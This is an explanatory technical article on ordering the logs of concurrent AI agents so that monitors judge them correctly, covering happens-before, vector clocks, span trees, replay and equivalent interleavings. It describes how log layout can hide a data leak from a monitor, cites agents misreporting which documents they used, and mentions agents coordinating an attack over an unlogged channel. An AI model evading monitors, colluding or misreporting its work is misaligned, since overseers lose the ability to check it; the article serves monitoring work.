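# How to show the logs of concurrent AI agents to a monitor when the events have no single order

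## Why the log of several agents has no single order

An AI agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that lets the model act. When the model writes a tool call, which is a request to use a tool (for example, to read a file, run a command or send an email), the program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and lets the model continue. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, on the page *Handle tool calls*, a call consists of an ID, a tool name and an input, and the program later uses the ID to match the result to its call.

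The program also keeps a log of the run. Each entry is an event: a model output, a tool call, a tool result, or a message that an agent sent or received. Since agents make mistakes and sometimes do things nobody asked for, developers use monitors to check them. A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads the log and returns a verdict, which can be a flag, a suspicion score, or a decision to allow an action, block it or escalate it to a human.

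When one agent does one thing at a time, its log lists events in the order they happened, and the monitor reads it from top to bottom. When several agents work at once, a language model still reads the log as one text in one order, but that order is partly an accident of which program wrote to the disk first or how somebody merged the files afterwards. This matters because whether an action does harm often depends on what happened before it. For example, an email can leak a secret only if its sender has already read it.

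### Where the overlap comes from

Even a single agent can produce a log with no single order. Claude models may by default put several tool calls into one response, and Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the developer's program run them all at once, one after another, or in any mixture. The exception is tools that operate a computer screen or a browser, whose calls the program must run in the order in which they appear, stopping at the first failure. In every case, the program returns all the results together in one message. Suppose a model calls two tools in one turn, one to copy a folder to an outside server and one to write a password into a file in that folder. Both calls succeed in either order, and the transcript shows two calls followed by two results either way, but the password is sent out only if it is written before the folder is copied. Anthropic suggests running tools with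 side effects or shared state in sequence, but a monitor cannot assume that the developer did so.

A main agent can also start subagents, which are separate agents that each handle part of its task in their own conversation. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, subagents run in the background by default, so the main agent continues with other work and learns the outcome from a notification in a later turn. By default, a main agent can start new subagents until 20 are running, and subagents can start their own, down to three layers below the main conversation. According to Anthropic's description for developers who build on the same software, only a subagent's final message returns to the parent, while the tool calls before it stay in the subagent's own transcript, which is a separate file. Someone who collects all the files therefore has the events of each transcript in order, but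 no single ordered list of all the events.

Some agents have no common parent directing them step by step. Members of a Claude Code agent team send messages to each other directly and can share a list of tasks. Anthropic does not give them separate copies of the files they work on, so two of them can work on the same file unless somebody divides the work. Anthropic also lets a person's separate sessions exchange messages when they run on different machines or in the cloud. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes how messages between agents can arrive in an order that nobody planned. In its example, a planning agent sends its plan to a human reviewer and then to an agent that executes it, and the reviewer and the executor both report to an orchestrator. The executor may deliver its result before the reviewer has picked up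 the plan. The paper's framework makes the orchestrator take in the reviewer's critique before the result, whichever arrives first. Bollig, Függer and Nowak know of no such formal guarantee in the popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

### Happens-before

Computer scientists met this problem long before there were language-model agents, in networks of machines that exchange messages with some delay. The standard treatment is by Leslie Lamport. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, treats a system as a set of processes, each of which is a sequence of events, and counts sending a message and receiving one as events too. "Happened before" is then the smallest relation that satisfies three rules:

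1. If *a* and *b* are events in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* happens before *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is the receipt of that same message, then *a* happens before *b*.
3. If *a* happens before *b* and *b* happens before *c*, then *a* happens before *c*.

"Smallest" means that the relation contains only the pairs these rules require. Lamport explains that *a* happens before *b* when *a* could have causally affected *b*. Two events are concurrent when neither happens before the other. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous. Two events an hour apart are concurrent if no chain of steps and messages leads from either to the other.

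The rules carry over to agents with small additions. Starting a subagent counts as sending it a message, and its final report counts as a message back. (Lamport says it would be trivial to let a process split into subprocesses, but leaves this out.) Similarly, if one agent writes a note to a shared file and another agent's read returns that note, the write happens before the read. Lamport assumes that the events of one process form a sequence, so each parallel tool call has to be treated as a short separate process. The model's turn happens before every call in the batch, and every result comes before the model's next turn, but the calls are concurrent with each other. The order also depends on what counts as an event. Lamport notes that "receiving a message" might mean the moment a signal arrives at the computer or the moment a program handles it, and that messages may not be handled in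 the order they arrive. Likewise, receiving a tool result might mean the moment the tool finishes or the moment the program adds the result to the conversation.

Happens-before is a partial order. No event comes before itself, the relation carries along chains as in the third rule, and some pairs of events have no order. A log file is a total order, in which every line stands above or below every other. An interleaving, also called a linear extension of the partial order, is one complete sequence of all the events that respects every recorded constraint. Lamport shows how to build one using a counter in each process. The process increases its counter between events and, when a message arrives, makes sure the counter exceeds the value sent with the message. Sorting all events by counter value, with ties broken by an arbitrary ranking of the processes, gives a sequence that never contradicts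 happens-before. But a different set of counters, equally correct, can give a different sequence, and every sequence consistent with happens-before comes from some correct set of counters, so the events determine only the partial order.

The order of lines in a log file is one interleaving among many. Some recent tools for agents account for this. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for debugging multi-agent failures. For each run, the system stores a graph of which events depended on which and, separately, the order in which the events came in, because the graph may permit several valid schedules.

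Timestamps are good evidence of the order of events when all the agents run on one machine and the events lie seconds apart. They are less reliable across machines, whose clocks disagree, and vector clocks (sets of counters that agents attach to their messages) work better there. But even perfect timestamps only show when events happened, and a monitor may need to know what information an agent had when it acted. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives a constructed example. One agent runs tests on a code change and another, the Committer, decides whether to merge the change. The tests pass, and the report reaches the Committer. A later check finds a failure, but the Committer merges the change before the message about the failure arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure appears before the merge, so a monitor that reads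 this log would block the merge. Blocking is sensible because the code failed a check, but it would be wrong to fault the Committer, which had received only the passing report.

### A run with six events

A small example makes the amount of freedom concrete. A main agent starts three subagents, and each of them does two things.

| Subagent | First event | Second event |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1: reads a customer file | a2: writes a summary of it to shared notes |
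| B | b1: reads the shared notes | b2: emails what it read to an outside address |
| C | c1: runs a linter, which checks code for likely errors | c2: runs a formatter, which tidies its layout |

Suppose that the log gives the tool and the file for each event but not the text that passed through, and that the notes held no customer data at the start. The only constraints on record are then that a1 comes before a2, b1 before b2 and c1 before c2. (The main agent's own events change nothing in the count. It starts all three subagents before any of the six events, and it hears from them after the last one.)

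Six events have 6! = 720 possible sequences. For each subagent, half of the sequences have its two events the wrong way round, and one division by 2 for each of the three leaves

6! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 720 / 8 = 90

interleavings. Any of them could be the order of the lines in the file.

Customer data leaves the company only if a2 comes before b1, so that B's read picks up A's summary. In that case the four events of A and B form a single chain, a1, a2, b1, b2, and the only freedom left is where C's two events fall among them. That gives 6! / (4! × 2!) = 15 interleavings. In the other 75, B reads the notes too early and emails something harmless. Both of the following respect everything in the log:

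- a1, c1, a2, b1, c2, b2 (leak)
- a1, c1, b1, a2, c2, b2 (no leak)

They differ by one swap of neighbours in the middle.

The interleavings are not equally likely, so the chance of a leak is not simply 15 in 90. If A is quick and B starts late, the leak is nearly certain. The count measures how many orders are consistent with the log, and in this case the log does not show whether the leak happened, which is what a monitor most needs to know. An order that mattered to what happened but that the log does not record is an undetermined order. A slightly better log would have settled it. If the log contained the text that b1 returned, and that text included the summary, then a2 must have happened before b1, and only the 15 leaking interleavings would remain.

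Running the task again does not reveal the order either, because the models make their decisions afresh. Luan and colleagues tried this with 536 failed runs of three multi-agent frameworks, with the models' randomness setting at zero. A complete rerun reproduced the failure only 67.97% of the time. Their system, which feeds the recorded results back in up to a chosen point, raised this to 80.78%. These figures show how little a second run can establish about the first, although they concern failures at web tasks and not the order of events.

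The count grows quickly. For *k* agents that do not communicate, with *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ events each, the number of interleavings is

(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)! / (*n*₁! × *n*₂! × … × *n*ₖ!)

The numerator counts all orderings of the events, and each factor in the denominator removes the reorderings of one agent's events. Three agents with four events each give 12! / (4!)³ = 34,650 interleavings. Twenty subagents, Claude Code's default limit, give about 8 × 10⁴¹ with only two events each. A real run has too many interleavings to show a monitor all of them.

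Messages between agents reduce the number of possible orders, sometimes greatly, and the formula no longer applies. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing with five actions. An agent creates a private network, then a subnetwork and a security group in either order. It must create the security group before authorizing it, and it starts the servers only when the subnetwork and the authorization are both in place. Five unconstrained actions would have 120 possible orders, but these have 3. One can list the orders by hand in small cases, but counting them, known as counting linear extensions, is #P-complete in general, which means no efficient exact method is known and most computer scientists expect none.

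Li and colleagues study the logs of single agents that act one step at a time, so in Lamport's sense the events are already in a total order. They look for the looser order that the task itself requires by comparing successful runs of the same task by different language models. If some runs create the subnetwork first and others create the security group first, neither has to precede the other. A monitor usually can't make this comparison because it has only one run.

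### What has to be decided

Somebody has to choose which of the 90 sequences the monitor reads, and often that choice is left to the code that merges the files. If the code prints each subagent's events as a block and happens to put B above A, the monitor reads about an email first and the customer file afterwards, and the run looks innocent. The same run looks like theft if A is above B.

Ideally, a monitor's verdict would stay the same when two independent actions are swapped in the log, and would respond when a swap changes what happened. C's linter has nothing to do with A's customer file, so moving c1 from one side of a1 to the other changes nothing in the world. If a monitor's suspicion score changes with that swap, the monitor is reacting to the layout of the log. Swapping a2 and b1 is different because the two orders describe different events, one of them a leak. Builders can test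 whether a monitor treats the two kinds of swap differently by sampling interleavings and comparing the verdicts.

Many monitoring set-ups avoid choosing an order across agents by reading each agent's log separately. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, a guide to the company's tool for scanning agent transcripts, notes that such tools have traditionally assumed a single conversation per agent, while modern coding agents run several subagents, often in parallel. The tool can scan each subagent's conversation independently. If a conversation is too long for the scanning model, the tool splits it and combines the results for the pieces, but it does not combine results across agents. In the example of six events, A's log shows an agent summarizing a file for its colleagues, B's shows an agent emailing some notes, and C's contains only housekeeping. A monitor that reads these logs separately might flag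 none of them, and it could not tell from any one log whether a2 came before b1.

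## Reconstructing which events had to come first

Finding out whether a2 came before b1 requires combining the logs of A and B. One way is to draw a graph in which every event is a node and an edge runs from one event to another if the logs prove that the first came earlier. A path from one event to another then shows that the first came earlier, even if no single edge connects them. If no path connects two events in either direction, the logs don't determine their order. The same graph can later serve as input for the monitor.

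### Collecting the edges

The easiest edges to find come from each agent's own log, especially if only one program writes to it. *L3M* (2026) describes agent software in which that program, called the sequencer, numbers every record and stores the record of a tool call before the tool starts. Tools run outside the sequencer and return their results with the ID of the call. The numbers give the order of the model's turns, but not of tools that ran in parallel. If records 41 and 42 are results from the same batch, the numbers show only which result reached the sequencer first. The calls in a batch therefore get no edges between them, but each call gets an edge to the result with its ID.

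A subagent adds one edge for its start and one for its final message. The second edge leads to the turn in which the parent received that message. If the subagent worked in the background, that may be many turns after the start. Everything the parent did in between is concurrent with the subagent's work unless the two exchanged messages or data.

The log entries for sending and receiving a message need to share a message ID so that they can be linked, because two messages can have identical text. If the monitor has to judge what an agent knew, as in the Committer example, the log should count a message as received when it enters the agent's context.

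Shared files and memory take more work because the reader and the writer don't send each other messages. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models agents with a shared memory in which a read returns the most recent earlier write. Under that rule, a version number on each read gives two edges: the read came after the write that produced the version and before the write that replaced it. In an example from *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), two agents read version 3 of a database schema, and a third agent then replaces it with version 4. The first two then write a migration script and tests for the wrong database. The version numbers alone are enough to prove that both reads came before the replacement.

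The edge from a read to the next write needs a separate label. It rules out some interleavings, but nothing passed from the reader to the writer, so it is not a happens-before edge in the sense of possible influence.

If the log has no version numbers, an extra field with the text that each read returned can show whether the read came before or after a write. In the six-event run, if the text from b1 contains A's summary and nobody else could have written it, b1 came after a2 and only the 15 leaking interleavings remain. If the summary is missing and nobody deleted it, b1 came before a2 and the other 75 remain.

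Matching by text fails if two agents write the same thing, such as "done", so version numbers are safer where the storage system provides them. An edge proves only that one event could have influenced another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes the steps that influenced an outcome from the evidence that supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Similarly, the edge from a2 to b1 shows that B had the summary, but the monitor still has to read the email to learn whether B sent it.

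### Vector clocks

In a long run, searching the graph for paths is slow. Vector clocks replace the search with a comparison of two lists of numbers. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the system, itself included. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the rules for updating agent *i*'s list *V*:

1. At a local event, add 1 to *V*[*i*].
2. When sending a message, add 1 to *V*[*i*] and attach the whole list to the message.
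3. When receiving a message, add 1 to *V*[*i*]. For every other agent *j*, set *V*[*j*] to the larger of its current value and the value in the message.

Event *x* happens before event *y* if every number in *x*'s list is less than or equal to the matching number in *y*'s list and the lists differ. If neither event happens before the other, they are concurrent.

In the six-event run, the write to the shared notes counts as sending and a read that returns the written text counts as receiving. The lists below give the counters for A, B and C in that order and leave out the main agent.

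| Event | Log without the text of b1 | Log in which b1 returned A's summary |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| a2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| b1 | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| b2 | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| c1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| c2 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

In the middle column, a2 has the larger first number and b1 has the larger second number, so they are concurrent. In the right-hand column, no number in a2's (2, 0, 0) is larger than the matching number in b1's (2, 1, 0), so a2 happens before b1. In both columns, C's events are concurrent with all of A's and B's events.

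Each number in an event's vector clock is a count of one agent's events in that event's causal past, meaning the events that could have influenced it. The email b2 has (2, 2, 0), so its causal past holds both of A's events, both of B's (b2 included), and none of C's. Bollig uses these counts to monitor agents while they run, in a system where every message carries the sender's vector clock and the receiver merges it with its own.

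If the agents didn't attach vector clocks to their events, a builder can compute the clocks afterwards. The builder goes through the events in any order that respects the happens-before edges. For each event, the builder takes the largest value of each counter among the event's direct predecessors, then adds 1 to the counter of the event's own agent. Parallel tool calls need their own counters.

Vector clocks track only possible influence. If the text of b1 had lacked the summary, b1 would have come before a2, but the clocks would still show them as concurrent because nothing passed from B to A. To exclude interleavings that put a2 before b1, a builder has to store that constraint in addition to the clocks.

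Some systems don't need full vector clocks. *Token Coherence* (2026), which proposes a way to keep shared documents up to date across agents, uses version numbers by default. These are enough to keep one document safe, but dependencies across several documents may require vector clocks.

### What span trees record

Many developers will start from traces in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation and holds a start time, an end time and usually the ID of a parent span. These parent IDs link the spans of a run into a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names and fields for operations such as creating an agent, invoking an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. The fields include the agent's name and ID, the conversation's ID, the model, the number of tokens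 and any error. A later edition adds a span for invoking a whole workflow. Both editions are marked "Development", so the fields may still change.

The tree is a good source for the edges from a parent agent to the subagents it starts. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, advises that the calling agent should emit the span for invoking another agent. The called agent then emits its own spans for model calls and tools, under its own name. A builder can see from such a trace which agent started which. The edge from a subagent back to its parent is less certain, because a background subagent may still be running when its parent's span ends.

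But parentage does not show where data went. In the six-event run, A, B and C are all children of the main agent, and the tree looks the same whether or not B read A's summary. The OpenTelemetry conventions for agent spans list no field that links a read to the write that produced its data. The model's input and output messages would often reveal the link, and the conventions require them to be in the order the model received them. But recording messages is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. A team that leaves them out for privacy loses the text that settled the order of a2 and b1. One compromise is to store a fingerprint (a hash) of the file version with every read and write, which lets a builder match reads to writes without keeping the text.

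Start and end times don't show which of two events came first if their spans overlap. Suppose a2's write runs from second 1 to second 4, and b1's read from second 2 to second 3. The write took effect at some point in those three seconds, and the trace does not show whether that was before or after the read. If a2's span had ended before b1's began, and the two clocks agreed, a2 would have come first. Even then, the times alone would not prove that b1 returned A's text, because the two subagents might have used different files.

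### Why replay needs the graph and the observed order

The graph leaves some pairs of events unordered, but the run happened in one particular order. SymTrace, the debugging system from Luan and colleagues, therefore stores both the graph and a record of the run. The edges of its graph are data or control dependencies. While the agents work, SymTrace saves every request to a model or tool, together with the result.

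To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents from the same starting state. Whenever they make a request, it compares the request's content and position with the record. If both match, SymTrace returns the stored result instead of running a model or tool. The replay stops at the first mismatch. Once the replay reaches a chosen event, SymTrace lets the agents continue live, for example with an added instruction meant to repair the failure.

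This requires both the graph and the list. The position check needs exactly one next request, but the graph can permit several. The list doesn't show which earlier results the chosen event depended on. Because SymTrace does not control the agents' scheduler, two concurrent requests could arrive in the opposite order on replay. The check would count that as a mismatch even if the swap changed nothing that mattered.

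Every event that SymTrace reused was identical to the original, but in 71% of the 536 cases it reused only two or three events before switching to live execution. In those cases, it reproduced the failure 9.8 percentage points more often than a complete rerun did. In cases with nine or more reused events, the difference was 25.7 points. The experiment measured how often failures recurred, so it does not show whether the graphs contained every dependency.

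Replay can also mislead someone who uses it to test an order, because a stored result doesn't recreate a side effect, as Luan and colleagues point out. If a replay of the six-event run returned the stored "success" for a2 and then let b1 run live, B would find no summary in the notes, because the replay hadn't written one. Whoever ran the replay would first have to restore the notes to their state after a2.

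### Inferring order from many runs

All the edges so far come from evidence about one run, whereas Li and colleagues compare many successful runs of the same task. Their method, BPOP, also models how an agent chooses among the actions available to it, because counting how often one action precedes another is misleading when agents merely have a habit of doing things in a certain order.

BPOP considers many possible partial orders and calculates how probable each would make the observed runs. At every step, the available actions *F* are those whose prerequisites are complete. The model assumes that agents prefer actions that more of the remaining work depends on. The probability that the agent chooses action *a* next is

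P(*a*) = (1 − ε) × (1 + S(*a*))^β / Σ (1 + S(*f*))^β + ε / |R|

where S(*a*) is the number of remaining actions that depend on *a*, the sum runs over all actions *f* in *F*, |R| is the number of remaining actions, and β sets how strong the preference is. The first term is zero if *a* is not available. The small constant ε leaves some probability for sequences that break the partial order, which can happen when a log entry arrives late.

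In the cloud example from the previous section, the agent may create either the subnetwork or the security group once the private network exists. One later step depends on the subnetwork (starting the servers), and two depend on the security group (the authorization and starting the servers). With β = 1 and ε = 0, the model gives the subnetwork a probability of 2/5 and the security group 3/5. Multiplying such probabilities along a run avoids counting interleavings.

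A random search over partial orders then gives a probability for each possible edge. Li and colleagues recommend keeping an edge if its probability is at least one third. This low threshold suits their purpose of carrying out the task automatically later, because an unnecessary edge only makes the program wait, but a missing one can make it start an action too early and crash.

BPOP was tested on six cloud-computing tasks with 5 to 12 steps, for which cloud architects had drawn the correct graphs by hand. The test data were runs by several language models and artificial sequences sampled from those graphs. The results were scored by edge F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most inferred edges are correct and most correct edges are found. In the best conditions BPOP reached 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the best of the simpler methods. On a scientific workflow with 41 tasks it reached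 0.79, missing 4 of 48 true edges and adding 20 false ones.

These results depend on the runs varying the order of independent actions. If every run does two independent actions in the same order, there is no way to tell from the data whether that order is required. In the tests of automatic execution, the average edge F1 was only 0.41 when 80% of the independent pairs appeared in both orders across the runs, and 0.87 when 90% did. The method also assumes that the runs succeeded and that the task's requirements stay the same from run to run.

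The larger problem for a monitor is that BPOP infers the order a task normally requires, which may differ from what happened in the run under review. If every successful run tests a code change before merging it, BPOP will infer an edge from testing to merging. An agent that merges first violates this order, but adding the edge to the graph of its run would rule out the order in which it acted. A builder can still use the edge as an expectation and have the monitor check whether the run met it.

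### Missing edges and false edges

A missing edge makes dependent events look concurrent. In the six-event run, losing the edge from a2 to b1 raises the number of possible interleavings from 15 back to 90, including 75 in which no leak occurred. The true order is still among them, but the monitor may read one of the others. Losing the edge is worse if the monitor receives only the causal past of the email, because A's events then disappear from its input.

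Agents often share information in ways that the log doesn't capture. Khan measured this with S-Bus, a server that logs each agent's reads of shared documents and their version numbers. When several agents worked together, the reads logged in a given step covered only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared documents in that step. An agent can also draw on what it read earlier, and counting its whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the references that the agents reported. The second figure is more relevant here, since an agent's own sequence links its earlier reads to its later actions. But it is too high, because the agents claimed to have used documents that they had not used, in 32% of cases according to a language-model judge and 49% according to a human annotator. Khan concludes that the log captured less than 70% of the genuine reads. This is direct evidence about concurrent agents,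 but it comes from one author's tests with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

Agents can also use a channel that nobody planned to log. In July 2026, for example, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face over an unsanctioned message board. A graph built only from approved channels would have no edges for such messages.

The log sometimes shows that an edge is missing. If a read returned text that no logged write produced, or an agent received a message that has no logged send, some event or channel is missing from the log. An edge may also be missing if an agent uses a password that appears nowhere in its causal past.

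False edges instead hide interleavings that were possible. They arise when a builder treats the order of lines in a merged file as proof of the order of events, trusts timestamps from two machines whose clocks disagree, or matches a read to the wrong one of two identical writes. Suppose B's clock runs slow and someone adds an edge from b1 to a2 because of the timestamps. Only the 75 harmless interleavings remain, so a monitor will clear the run even if it reads them all carefully. An unjustified edge from a2 to b1 leaves only the 15 leaking interleavings, and the monitor may accuse agents that did nothing wrong.

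So the rule that an extra edge is the less harmful mistake holds for running a task but not for monitoring one. BPOP's results show that such edges can be common. Even with full variety in the cloud tasks, 15% of the observed successful runs violated the order it inferred. A monitor that took this order as fact would treat those runs as impossible.

Some false edges are easy to catch. If the edges form a cycle, at least one of them is wrong, since no event can come before itself. If there is a trustworthy record of the observed order, any edge that contradicts it is also wrong. These checks miss a false edge that contradicts neither the other edges nor the record, so each edge should carry a note of the evidence behind it, such as a matching call ID, a version number or two timestamps. Only edges that the evidence proves should rule out interleavings, but a timestamp from an unreliable clock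 can still be shown to the monitor as a hint.

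## Deciding which reorderings leave a run equivalent

If the log lacks the text that b1 returned, the graph of the six-event run still permits 90 interleavings, but most of them differ only in trivial ways. To find the differences that matter, a builder can check whether swapping each pair of events would have changed anything.

### Independent actions

Two actions are independent in a given state if they meet three conditions:

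1. Either order is possible, so neither action blocks the other or makes it fail.
2. Both orders lead to the same final state of the files, databases, accounts and so on.
3. Each action returns the same result in both orders.

If this holds in every state that the run could have reached, the actions are independent without qualification.

The pair a2 and b1 fails only the third condition. The notes end up containing A's summary whether A writes it before or after B reads them, but b1 returns the summary only if a2 comes first. Definitions of independence for ordinary programs often include only the first two conditions, because the state already includes each program's variables. An agent's context could also be included in the state, but a separate condition is easier to check against a log.

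Every other pair of events from different subagents is independent. The email b2 contains text that B already has, so it makes no difference whether A writes to the notes before or after B sends it. C's linter and formatter work on code that A and B never touch. Two events from the same subagent count as dependent because happens-before fixes their order.

### The two classes of the six-event run

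Swapping two neighbouring independent events gives another description of the same run. A class of sequences connected by such swaps is called a Mazurkiewicz trace, which is unrelated to an OpenTelemetry trace. Earnshaw, Nester and Román (2025), in *Resourceful traces for commuting processes*, start from a dependency relation, which is a set of pairs of actions that may interfere with each other. The relation is symmetric, so if *x* depends on *y* then *y* depends on *x*, and every action depends on itself. Two sequences are equivalent if one can be turned into the other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring actions that do not depend on each other.

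In their example, two jobs sent to the same printer have to stay in order, but jobs sent to separate printers can run in either order.

The dependent pairs in the six-event run are a1 and a2, b1 and b2, c1 and c2, and a2 and b1. One can start from a leaking sequence and move C's events to the front, one swap at a time:

- a1, c1, a2, b1, c2, b2
- c1, a1, a2, b1, c2, b2
- c1, a1, a2, c2, b1, b2
- c1, a1, c2, a2, b1, b2
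- c1, c2, a1, a2, b1, b2

Permitted swaps can never move b1 in front of a2, because the two would first have to become neighbours, and the rule forbids swapping them. The 15 interleavings with a2 before b1 therefore form one class and the 75 with b1 before a2 form the other, so the order of these two events is the only uncertainty that matters in this log.

Two sequences of the same events are equivalent exactly when they put every dependent pair in the same order, so you can compare them without searching for a series of swaps. If the log leaves the order of *d* dependent pairs open, there are at most 2^*d* equivalence classes. There may be fewer, because some combinations of orders would require an event to come before itself.

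### One representative per class

Model checkers are programs that search a system's possible executions for errors. Many use partial-order reduction, which examines one or a few executions from each class of equivalent executions and skips the rest. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) points out that this works because a model checker can select which executions to explore. A monitor watching a running system can't, so it must handle independent actions in whatever order they arrive.

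Once the log is finished, a builder can construct the representatives. For each dependent pair whose order is open, the builder picks an order and adds it to the graph as a provisional edge. If the edges form a cycle, that combination of orders is impossible. Otherwise, any sequence that respects all the edges can serve as its representative. The six-event run needs two transcripts instead of 90, and the monitor's verdicts on them can later be combined.

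The saving depends on how much the agents share. Twenty subagents with two events each have about 8 × 10⁴¹ interleavings. These form one class if the subagents share nothing, and at most 1,024 classes if ten pairs of dependent events could each occur in either order. If each of the twenty instead writes a different text to the same file, the writes alone can occur in 20! orders, which gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ classes.

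A builder looking for one particular harm can narrow the search further by working backwards. *DissProve* (Fontenot, Kaki and Chang, 2026) does this for network protocols. It starts from a forbidden state, such as two computers recording different leaders for the same election, and traces back only through events that could have contributed to it. In the six-event run, this approach leads from the email to B's read and then to A's write, skipping C's events. DissProve can analyze the code behind every step, but a language model's decisions have no such code.

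Printing each agent's events as a block and trying the blocks in every order saves effort, but it can miss a class of equivalent runs. These layouts cover both classes for the six-event run, but they fail for an incident that *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured on a live Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run software in containers). A faulty update had left three services on a wrong software image. Agent A scanned the cluster for affected services and then repaired them. Agent B read the image of one of these services and used it to create a canary, a trial copy meant to take a small share of live traffic later. Both agents reported success, but the canary was left on the bad image. This happened because A scanned before the canary existed and B read the image before A repaired it, and printing either agent's whole block first reverses one of these two orderings.

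Reduced to four events, the incident has two dependent pairs across the agents. A's scan depends on B's creation of the canary, and B's read depends on A's repair. The six possible interleavings fall into three classes:

| Sequences | Canary's image at the end |
|---|---|
| scan, repair, read, create | good, because B copies the repaired image |
| read, create, scan, repair | good, because A's scan finds the canary and A repairs it too |
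| the four others | bad |

The two block layouts are the only sequences in which nothing goes wrong, so a monitor that saw only those would never read a transcript of what happened.

### Finding dependent tool calls

Nobody can try every pair of calls in every state, so a builder needs a shortcut. Lyu and colleagues give each call *x* a footprint, consisting of the set R(*x*) of things it reads and the set W(*x*) of things it writes. Two calls conflict if either one writes something that the other reads or writes:

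W(*x*) ∩ (R(*y*) ∪ W(*y*)) ≠ ∅ or W(*y*) ∩ (R(*x*) ∪ W(*x*)) ≠ ∅

If the footprints are complete, calls that don't conflict are independent. Two reads of the same file never conflict. The rule is conservative, since some conflicting calls do commute, such as two calls that each add 1 to a counter and return nothing.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives such declarations for an office assistant with 18 tools. The tool that changes a calendar event reads and writes the event with the given ID, and the tool that searches the calendar reads all events. A wildcard replaces any argument that is unknown when the program analyses the call, so an update to an unknown event conflicts with every call that touches any event. A monitor should use the same default. If nobody knows what a shell command touched, the monitor should treat it as dependent on everything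 that other agents did at the time.

Footprints can be incomplete even when the arguments are known. As Lyu and colleagues note, one Kubernetes configuration command can trigger further changes that don't appear in its arguments, so the tool's builder has to declare its effects. Many tools already carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. These labels are advisory, and Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found them too coarse to show what a call does.

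Software that runs agents often uses the opposite default. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system for research groups that runs tools in parallel unless a flag forbids it. Eleven tools carry the flag, and the other 34 are read-only or idempotent, meaning that repeating a call leaves the same state as making it once. The argument is that a forgotten flag causes a visible error in the next test, whereas a needless flag would slow the system down without anyone noticing. For a monitor, a missing dependency is the worse error. A needless dependency adds a class to read, but a missing one merges two classes, and the representative that the monitor reads may come from the harmless one. Two idempotent calls can also depend on each other. Moving a meeting to three o'clock is idempotent, and so is moving it to four, but the meeting's final time depends on which call runs last.

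Methods that estimate dependencies usually don't establish whether reordering two events leaves a run equivalent. *ParaAgent* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether one tool needs a value or a state that the other produces. Two withdrawals from one account don't need each other, yet their order can matter. *TraceAegis* (2025), a system for spotting unusual agent behaviour, treats tools on the same level of a hierarchy as interchangeable if past runs used them in both orders. But a2 and b1 could easily occur in both orders across a hundred runs, with a leak in some of them. The partial orders that Li and colleagues infer have the same limitation, since a task can succeed in two orders that have different side effects.

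A builder can test the pairs that remain doubtful in a copy of the environment:

1. Restore the state from just before the two calls.
2. Run the calls with their recorded arguments in one order, and save the results and the final state.
3. Restore the state again and run the calls in the other order.
4. Compare the results, the errors and the final states.

Running one order twice first helps to identify differences that reordering didn't cause, such as timestamps and random IDs. Kovalenko and Redchych use a similar check in a program that removes or rearranges unnecessary calls. The program accepts a change only if a replay reaches the same final state without new errors. This check is too lenient for a monitor because it would accept a swap of a2 and b1, so the comparison also has to include what each call returned.

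A test that finds a difference proves dependence. If it finds none, the calls are independent in the state the builder tested, which may not be the state they ran in. Some environments can't be copied, such as the production databases and live clusters that Lyu and colleagues mention, and an external email or a payment can't be taken back. A fake mail server can replace the real one for the test, but where no substitute exists, the builder should treat the pair as dependent.

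### Hard cases

If two agents withdraw $30 and $50 from an account holding $100, both withdrawals succeed in either order and leave $20. If the tool returns only "done", the two calls are independent in that state. If it returns the new balance, they are dependent, because the agent that withdraws $30 sees $70 in one order and $20 in the other. With $60 in the account, whichever withdrawal comes first succeeds and the other fails, so the final balance also depends on the order.

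Many calls commute only in some states. The footprint rule always marks the two withdrawals as dependent because both write the balance. A builder can make an exception if the log proves that the account held enough money for both and that no other event could have changed that. Even when calls are dependent, the log can sometimes show their order. If the account held $60 and the log shows that only the $30 withdrawal succeeded, that withdrawal came first.

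A shared rate limit can make the order of two seemingly unrelated calls matter. Suppose two agents use the same key for an online service that will accept only one more request this minute. One agent asks for a weather report and the other for a price list. Whichever request comes second will fail, so the remaining quota belongs in both footprints. When plenty of quota is left, the order doesn't matter unless the service also returns the number of remaining requests. On a strict reading of the third condition, that number alone makes the calls dependent. A sensible builder would ignore the number if no agent is likely to act on it, and should record the exception.

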